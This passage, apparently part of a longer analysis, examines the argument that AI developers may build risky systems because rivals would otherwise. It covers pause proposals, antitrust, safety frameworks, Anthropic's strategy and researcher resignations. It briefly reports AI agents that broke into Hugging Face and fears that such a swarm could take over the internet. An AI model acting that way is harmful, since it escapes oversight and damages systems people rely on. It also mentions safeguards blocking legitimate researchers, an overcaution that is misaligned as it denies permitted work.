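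The less people expected their vote to matter, the more likely they were to vote to kill. Most overestimated how much it mattered, and Falk and colleagues calculate that accurate beliefs would have led to even more votes to kill. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants developers to estimate more carefully how replaceable they are. Still, 17.9% of those who were certain their vote made no difference refused the money, as George refuses his job.

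Frontier developers watch one another, so their situation may be closer to another version of the charity experiment, in which the members of 30 groups chose one at a time and saw the earlier choices. About a third of people took the money when nobody before them had, and about 95% took it once somebody had. Two of the 30 donations survived.

Some people also seem to like not knowing whether they caused the harm. In an earlier version of the mouse study, Falk and Szech (2016) let people choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them in proportion to it. More than 30% chose a probability between 0 and 100%, and they took longer to decide than the others. Falk and Szech suggest that choosing a probability in between let these people take some of the money and still think well of themselves.

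Students with €10 at stake are in a very different position from executives with billions at stake, who also have lawyers and reputations to consider. But even in the laboratory, people don't always use the excuse. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people were more willing to act selfishly when someone else could otherwise do so, but only if no social norm classified the action as immoral. The result with the mice is consistent with this if killing a laboratory mouse for money isn't firmly taboo, and it may not be, since 46% of people were willing to do it when deciding alone.

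If the same holds for companies, the excuse that someone else would build them anyway should already be weak for tools that undress real people in photographs, because most people condemn those tools. No comparable norm forbids training a more capable model. Criticism of developers who race could help establish one, and so have some effect even if it never changes a law.

### Rules that depend on competitors

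OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for the gravest risks, was never mainly about harms like those in the Raine case. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains a clause, introduced that April, that lets the company adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even then, it promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

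This is the replacement argument with conditions, which are better than nothing. A competitor must actually have released the dangerous system, so a forecast isn't enough. But being more protective than a careless competitor is a low bar. Suppose every developer had such a clause and scored 10 for its safeguards, and then one fell to 4. The rest could fall to 5. If the worst developer then fell to 2, the others could fall to 3 and still truthfully say that they were more careful than the worst. The requirement not to add to the overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it meets that requirement.

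The 2025 wording may already be out of date. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release.

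Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies more heavily on the replacement argument than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, because of what competitors might do if it paused.

Anthropic dropped a promise because other developers might race, but it did not promise to stop if they stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) notes that the company had expressed interest in a mutual pause but that its new policy "stops short of an explicit commitment".

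The essay that Felstead quotes came closer to such a commitment. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) presented it as a call for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves too fast for society to manage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, describing the essay as rhetoric that requires no sacrifice from a company that will go on racing and point to less cautious competitors. He is right that the offer required no sacrifice in June, because nobody had built a system for checking whether a developer had stopped. But if Anthropic later fails to honour the offer, critics could use it against the company, as California is already using OpenAI's old warnings against OpenAI.

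### Stopping if others stop

People who propose a conditional pause on AI development often end up defending a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this in an imaginary dialogue where the supporter keeps explaining that China would pause too, and the opponent keeps asking what happens when China doesn't. The supporter would much rather discuss the real difficulties, which are that China might refuse or might agree and then cheat.

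The campaign group StopTheRace.ai planned a protest on 21 March 2026 outside the offices of major AI companies. It wanted each company to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company agreed to stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group left out Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis had already informally agreed to something similar in principle. At Davos that January, an interviewer had asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country would pause. Shapira's *Special Report* quotes his answer as "I think so." Shapira complains that one of Google DeepMind's policy leads later went online to mock the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which leaves it unclear whether Hassabis was speaking for the company.

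A promise like this is easy to make because its condition is so unlikely to be met. As with the mice, one refusal is enough to prevent agreement. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten agreed. With twenty companies, the chance falls to 12%. Anthropic's version covers only well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, so its condition is much more likely to be met, but a company just outside that group could then catch up.

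Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, points to the Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out how to pause work on altering genes until they had safety practices in place. This precedent is encouraging, but those scientists were mostly academics with far less money at stake than a frontier developer has.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one frontier developer go first and stop its work on more capable models, on terms it sets for itself, and move the staff to safety research and products. If the others don't follow, it would resume training.

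The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show why this might work. Suppose A stops and announces that it will resume a third of the way through the period unless B has stopped as well. If B ignores this, it races alone for a third of the time and against A for the rest:

1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2

B would have got 3 by stopping. A's threat to resume has therefore lowered the lone racer's payoff to 2, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game, provided that B believes the threat. If B doesn't follow, A gets 2/3 instead of the 1 it would have had by racing throughout. If q is the probability that B follows, stopping first is worth it for A when:

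3q + 2/3 × (1 − q) > 1, or q > 1/7

One in seven is a low threshold, but the calculation assumes that A can catch up after it resumes. If B's head start halves A's payoff for the rest of the period, q has to be above one in four.

Irving was replying to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that a company must stop regardless of what its competitors do. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, but if nobody can arrange one, wants the leading companies that take safety seriously to stop together just before they reach superintelligence, for as long as their lead allows, and use the time to study how to control the most advanced models. Alexander argues that a company that stops early and alone would waste its lead studying weaker models. This is a strong objection to stopping for good, but a weaker one to stopping for a few weeks to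 see who follows.

Irving also doubts that companies would make conditional promises more readily than they would agree to plain pauses, because a conditional promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which companies seldom like. That is probably true, but it also counts against his own plan, since the company must decide whether anyone has followed.

Employees could make conditional promises too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge to stop work on more capable models for a set number of months if enough staff at every frontier developer sign. This would not require persuading executives, but if too few staff at any one company signed, everyone else would again be released from the pledge.

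### Why a safety pause can look like a cartel

Two companies that agree to sell less can also get 3 each instead of 1, at their customers' expense. The payoff table leaves out customers and anyone else a model might hurt, so a safety pause and a cartel look the same in it, and American courts may have trouble telling them apart.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few types of agreement outright. A deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not be a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme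 Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy.

The risk depends on how developers design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work until the problem is under control. Felstead assesses several ways of arranging such a pause.

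| Design | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| All hire the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Separate contracts with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers sign an agreement | The agreement and its penalties | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
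| Congress requires pauses | The law | Little, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Even a company that expected to win in court might not want years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

Irving's plan looks safer because one company acts alone, but announcing the conditions in public could still cause legal problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had said on a call with analysts that it would stop competing with a rival for customers, but would start again if the rival didn't do the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A company that paused because its model was dangerous would have a much better justification, but its lawyers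 would still want to check the announcement for this risk.

Felstead doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, and that caution is sensible in an industry with so few leading firms. The antitrust agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. As a narrower remedy, they could say when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright.

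### The White House Accord and the two governments

Governments could remove much of the antitrust problem by ordering a pause, but they haven't. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

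Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all three. None of these promises commits a company to slow down or makes its conduct depend on what other companies do. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord makes every company responsible for developing "its own technology" safely.

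The outside audits could still help, because a conditional pause needs someone who can inspect several companies. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The auditors also report to each company's own board, so a competitor deciding whether to trust that company would learn little, because it wouldn't see the audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on what to share, if their lawyers allow it.

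At the signing, Trump said of the contest with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser". That describes a race with a single prize and a lot of enmity, the conditions under which, according to *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut safety most. His government has limited who may use certain models, such as Fable 5, but Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

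Some developers now want governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act collectively and for governments to change their incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. Changing the incentives would lower the reward for racing alone, and monitoring would raise p. OpenAI promised to publish detailed proposals later.

A group of researchers has published a detailed proposal for a pause of about ten years, enforced through the design of chips. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that cheating would be hard to hide, because training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The most advanced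 chipmaking machines also come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. The group admits that the pause would end if better training methods let developers build such models with far fewer chips.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would hold, noting that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognized five nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb, so these cases mainly show that a treaty does little to stop countries outside it. This may be a worse problem for AI, since a single country outside a pause could restart the race.

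The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that it should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious about slowing down, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This is roughly Irving's plan with countries in place of companies. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

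Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, American companies would not have enough time without an agreement with China, even if they trusted one another completely.

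## Whether a careful developer should stay at the frontier

A developer that can't arrange a pause with everyone else must still decide whether to keep building models it considers dangerous. Anthropic argues that a careful developer lowers the risk for everybody by taking part, most effectively at the frontier. This is the most ambitious version of the replacement argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it in two essays in the autumn of 2026, while people who share his fears were arguing about whether it was just an excuse.

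### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a dilemma. If Anthropic doesn't build AI, people lose the benefits or authoritarian powers get the technology, but building it too fast would be reckless. His "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that companies compete on. In the sequel, which came out at the end of November, Amodei explains how this is supposed to reduce the risk. In premises, the argument runs:

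1. Many others can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not a careful developer takes part.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how developers build it.
3. Rivals adopt a careful developer's practices, and adopt them more readily if it is a commercial success.
4. This removes more risk than the developer adds.

Therefore a careful developer should stay at the frontier.

The second premise, that a developer's care reduces the risks, is true, but the size of the reduction matters. If good practice could only bring a 30% risk down to 25%, the premise would still be true, but few people would want anyone to build the model. Amodei points out that a criminal's chance of building a biological weapon with a model depends on the developer's safeguards, and that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether it will hold the model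 back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Amodei calls the process in the third premise a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei also asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

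The fourth premise is the weak point, and Amodei comes close to admitting it. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has struggled with this for six years. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. This matters because a developer can also choose how close to the frontier to be. In the formula for the harm a developer adds, suppose that a company in first place prevents 30 units of harm by influencing others and adds 20 by speeding them up, while in second place it would prevent 24 and add 10. It would then prevent a net 10 units of harm in first place and 14 in second. Zvi raises much the same objection, without the numbers. Amodei doesn't estimate either effect, so even if his essays show that Anthropic should exist, they don't show that it should lead.

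Amodei does now want everyone to go more slowly. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have been useless, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a lot, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

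Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. He rejects a full pause because he worries about authoritarian states, sees large benefits in AI, and believes that safe development is possible. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. The column cites a mathematical model in which a country that has fallen behind stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, rather than when it runs short of chips. Amodei devotes far more of his essay to chips than to that fear.

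### What rivals have copied

The best example of a practice that spread is the safety framework, a company's published policy on the tests and safeguards its models need. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then developed their own frameworks, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wrote the idea into law. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, and Zvi doesn't dispute the claim in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic probably deserves a good part of the credit, though the other companies might eventually have written something similar under pressure from governments.

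Less encouragingly, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the strictest part of its own framework, in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rivals had copied the framework, but the pressure of competing with them still led Anthropic to drop the promise. If the race to the top had brought those rivals up to Anthropic's level, the company would have had much less reason to do so.

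Withdrawing a promise also does harm that a comparison of safeguards doesn't capture. Zvi argues that people had relied on Anthropic's commitment, and that breaking it made later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. That seems right, because a conditional pause depends on companies believing one another, and the company with the best reputation for caution has now shown that it will change its terms when competition gets tough.

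More recently, Anthropic decided in September to let in embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI, a rival, responded quickly with the same commitment. According to Zvi, though, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, but an endorsement doesn't oblige them to do anything.

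The recruiting story is plausible, since these companies compete fiercely for a small number of people, but it rests on Amodei's own account. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see, and a rival can match an announcement much more easily than the work behind it.

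### What Anthropic gave up, and what it sped up

In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of things Anthropic had done over the past year that were hard to reconcile with its image. Amodei replied with his own list, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and using biology safeguards so strict that they block legitimate researchers and give competitors a selling point.

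Amodei's most interesting example is Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In between, it gave access only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting, and says many companies secured their systems as a result.

This is the best case for having a careful developer in front, because a less careful leader could have released the model in February. But if Anthropic was several months ahead, then without it nobody would have had a model like Mythos for several months. By holding the model back until June, Anthropic gave defenders back much of the time that its own speed had taken away. Defenders did benefit from being able to use the model during those months while attackers couldn't, but that benefit is smaller than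 the four months of protection it first appears to be.

Zvi accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Either way, an expensive choice mainly shows that a company is sincere. It doesn't show that the company's existence makes the whole field safer, because that also depends on how the company has affected the pace of AI development.

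Calvin's list includes a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions, made before he called for a slower pace. He accepted that some later items could have been handled better, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark is hard to reconcile with his own footnote.

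None of this proves that rivals went faster because of Anthropic. Proof would require internal evidence from them, such as a budget that grew after one of Anthropic's releases. If Chinese laboratories trained their models on Claude's outputs, as has been claimed, that is more direct evidence. The industry's history is also suggestive, because OpenAI began as an alternative to Google and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI. The belief that a better company should join the race has therefore helped create two of the three leading competitors.

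Anthropic's latest sacrifice is hard to assess from outside. With his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But the company had already disclosed in its stock market prospectus that training would be delayed by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is very probably real. It is less clear how much the delay hurt the company. Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

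### The dispute over stopping alone

Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* defends something close to Amodei's position. SURA is the call to stop regardless of what competitors do, and it is aimed at employees and countries as well as companies. Under SURA, even a safety researcher who thinks their employer is better than its competitors should quit.

Zvi summarises Alexander's reasoning as two plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause, which Alexander prefers but thinks unlikely. Plan C is the fallback, and it needs careful companies to be in the lead at the end. If campaigners persuade the most worried companies and researchers to leave the field, and the pause then fails, people who never worried will be in charge at the critical moment. Alexander has held a version of this view for years. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace reports his earlier argument that criticising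 AI developers mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so reckless developers get there first.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe if there is a global pause. Without one, it has a 75% chance if careful companies are at the frontier and 60% if they have left. If the chance of a pause is 10% and the careful companies stay, the overall chance is:

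0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.77

If they leave, the chance of a pause, p, has to rise far enough that:

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.77, or p > 0.49

Their departure would have to make a pause about five times as likely, which is a lot to expect. But if careful companies make less difference, so that the chance without them is 72% instead of 60%, p only has to exceed 22%. Someone who doubts that Anthropic is much safer than OpenAI can therefore favour stopping alone without being especially hopeful about a pause.

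Zvi says Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail, and agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and researcher stopped. But nobody can make that happen. A campaign might persuade one company to slow down or a few dozen people to resign, and Zvi thinks either would probably help Plan A and may even help Plan C. This is a good reply to the arithmetic above, which compares everyone staying with everyone leaving. That comparison also leaves out Geoffrey Irving's proposal for a pause that ends if nobody follows.

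Zvi's other objection is moral. A person helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. When Alexander compared working on frontier models with using them, Zvi was appalled and replied that this was the old excuse that someone else will do the evil thing if I don't. Zvi does allow that a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes justify doing something that seems evil, and Amodei would presumably say that he has done that analysis. But Zvi's argument shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A company that exposes everyone to a 10% risk of death can't justify it just by saying that its rivals would make it 11%. It has to show that it looked hard for a way to avoid both.

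In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with the crude nationalism of an American entrepreneur who wants his own side to win, and concludes that the two plans amount to the same thing. In both, the argument is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should get there first. Alexander once praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, meaning that it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Nearly everyone is sure of being right, and racing to build superintelligence works equally well for all of them, so it lacks this asymmetry.

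Vitalik ties this to the golden rule of acting in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every developer that trusted its own judgement raced, they would create the race they all say they fear. A defender of Plan C can reply that the rule should be "race only if you really are more careful", which would be fine for everyone to follow, but that rule works only if someone other than the racer can apply it. Vitalik's objection allows that one developer may well be more careful than the others, but that developer's confidence is no evidence of it, since the others are confident too.

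### How long a lead would last

Plan C needs a lead long enough to be useful. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. According to Zvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The lead may be much shorter than that. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (LessWrong, 29 November 2026), CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead for alignment research, and afterwards use far more powerful AI for some decisive act to secure the future. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month. If that is right, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would be enough to use it all up.

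Being careful now therefore uses up months of lead that a developer could use to be careful later. A company that holds back Mythos or delays a training run has a smaller lead at the end, while one that saves its lead has to behave much like any other racer until then. Amodei's essays avoid this problem by asking for laws that would slow everyone. Without such laws, a developer following Plan C always has a reason to put off being careful.

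CA23 acknowledges that few other plans for reaching lasting safety exist in any detail, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Those are reasons to want the company to exist and to be rich. They support the final sprint much less, because influence over laws and competitors takes years to have an effect and a sprint would leave only weeks.

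The strategy CA23 describes is an inference, and it differs from the public position of Amodei, who wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Jasmine Sun reads the company similarly. She wrote in the New York Times, as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, that the company will use the money from its listing to buy the computing power to reach that point before its rivals do.

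### When one researcher leaves

An employee can also use the replacement argument, usually with better evidence than a company has. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and many applicants, so if one researcher quits, someone else will soon do most of the same work. The researcher is in much the same position as George, the chemist who was offered a job in weapons research.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his explanation of why the companies continue. He said that many staff at OpenAI hadn't understood the stakes, while those at Anthropic had but believed that someone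 less careful would build the technology first if they didn't. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that a company shouldn't settle such a question in its internal chats.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public the next day that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger stayed in his job, even though he agreed with Coxon, who had quit, about the danger and the state of the work.

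Their jobs may explain part of this. A departure very slightly slows the work of making models more capable if the person was a pretraining researcher, and the work of making them safe if they were an alignment researcher, whose replacement may be worse at the job or care less. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a better reason for Hubinger to stay than it would have been for Coxon. The philosopher Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character, a job in which an unworried person could do some damage. The distinction isn't clear-cut, because safety work also helps a company sell its models, but it makes Alexander's objection to SURA stronger for safety staff than for the people who build the next model.

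Coxon's departure can't have slowed Anthropic much, but his announcement drew wide attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw the posts, two current employees publicly agreed with them, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after the resignation, but it would be rash to credit Coxon, because Amodei gave other reasons for it and an essay of that length was probably already in the works. Zvi thinks it obvious that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm works. He is plainly right that it draws attention, but there is less evidence that it changes policy, since no American law had paused any AI development by the end of November.

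A colleague could have done Coxon's job but could not have replaced him in warning the public, because people listened to him for what he had seen and given up. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, two months short of when his shares would have started to vest. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions that he later pledged to donate his equity, presumably from OpenAI. A tenth resignation with the same message would get a fraction of the coverage. Staying is also useful. Hubinger's reply made news because he still worked at Anthropic.

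Coxon's account was less damning than the headlines. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that growing pressure would force it to start cutting corners, and that people were using an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. His testimony supports Anthropic's claim to have been careful so far, but gives reason to doubt its confidence that it can stay careful. He was also more hopeful about coordination than the companies were, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American developers more likely.

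### Who decides which developer is the careful one

Amodei's argument depends on the developer being more careful than whoever would replace it, and the people who make that judgement at Anthropic have a large stake in the answer. The company raised $81 billion when it listed in November, which made nearly all its staff millionaires. According to The Week, one former employee says that many of them think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power. They may be sincere, but a person who sincerely believes that their company must win will tend to read each new piece of evidence as a reason for it to win.

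Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long opposed building superintelligence, gives an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In a television interview in September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately disavowed this. The slip was small, but it favoured the company on exactly the point where an outsider would need to trust it.

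Karpf, a critic of technology companies, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Karpf objects that whether readers see responsible leadership or salesmanship in the September essay depends almost entirely on whether they already think Amodei is the good one. Karpf also argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off the stock market listing.

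A proposal can be good even if it helps its author, so the first complaint isn't decisive. But a rule that slows everybody favors whoever is ahead when it starts, which is a reason for someone else to draft it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's finding that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden parts of state law and set what Calvin called an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

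Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem by letting outsiders check, but Karpf doubts that they can. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will end up applying for those jobs. If the company's backers match the salary, the evaluators won't be independent. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there by law and can impose fines. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

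In September, Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and asks Congress to require audits, evaluators and limits on speed. Until Congress acts, however, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is careful enough. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Zvi asks how he would find out. The head of alignment science has already said that there is no plan, and that evidently wasn't enough to make the company stop.

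So8res argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it is right. His argument provides a useful test because outsiders can apply it without first deciding which company is the good one. A developer that says competition forces it to build should be using its money and political influence to end that competition. By this test, Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its call for speed limits count in its favour, while its draft bill and its remark about second place count against it.

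## What the replacement argument leaves unanswered about present harms

A developer could be more careful than its rivals, and right that someone else would build powerful AI if it didn't, and still sell a chatbot that gives suicidal teenagers bad answers. The replacement argument defends the decision to build a technology, but most complaints about present harm concern much smaller decisions, such as whether to release an image tool before blocking requests to undress people.

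### Three things that might exist anyway

The argument that "someone else would build it" supports only the claim that the world would still have the same technology if a given developer had never existed. It does not support the further claims that a similar product would exist, or that the product would have the same safeguards with the same gaps.

Without xAI, for example, other companies would still have built models that edit photographs, and undressing websites would still have operated. It is much less likely that another company would have put such a tool inside a large social network, let people use it publicly on strangers' pictures, and launched it without effectively blocking requests to undress people. xAI made those choices with Grok, and it was able to keep its image models when it began blocking the requests in January.

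To excuse the missing block, xAI would have to show that the company that took its place would have left it out too. Such a claim can be true. For example, if chatbots flatter people because people reward flattery, a replacement would probably flatter them as well. But the evidence has to come from how rivals design their products, which can't be inferred from a forecast of how fast they can train models.

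### Harm beyond what already exists

Researchers can compare a model with what would exist anyway more carefully by estimating its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing this with open-weight models. An analyst names the threat, estimates how large it is without open models, and checks how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Six of seven earlier misuse studies had omitted or only partly completed at least one of these steps.

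How much harm a new model adds depends on the kind of harm. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the same models. That judgment is now dated, since by mid-2026 one security firm thought an open-weight model had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos. For sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but open models made it far easier for those without any skill. So a new tool can add a lot of harm even when an old one can do the same thing. Grok probably did, because people could use it without leaving their social network.

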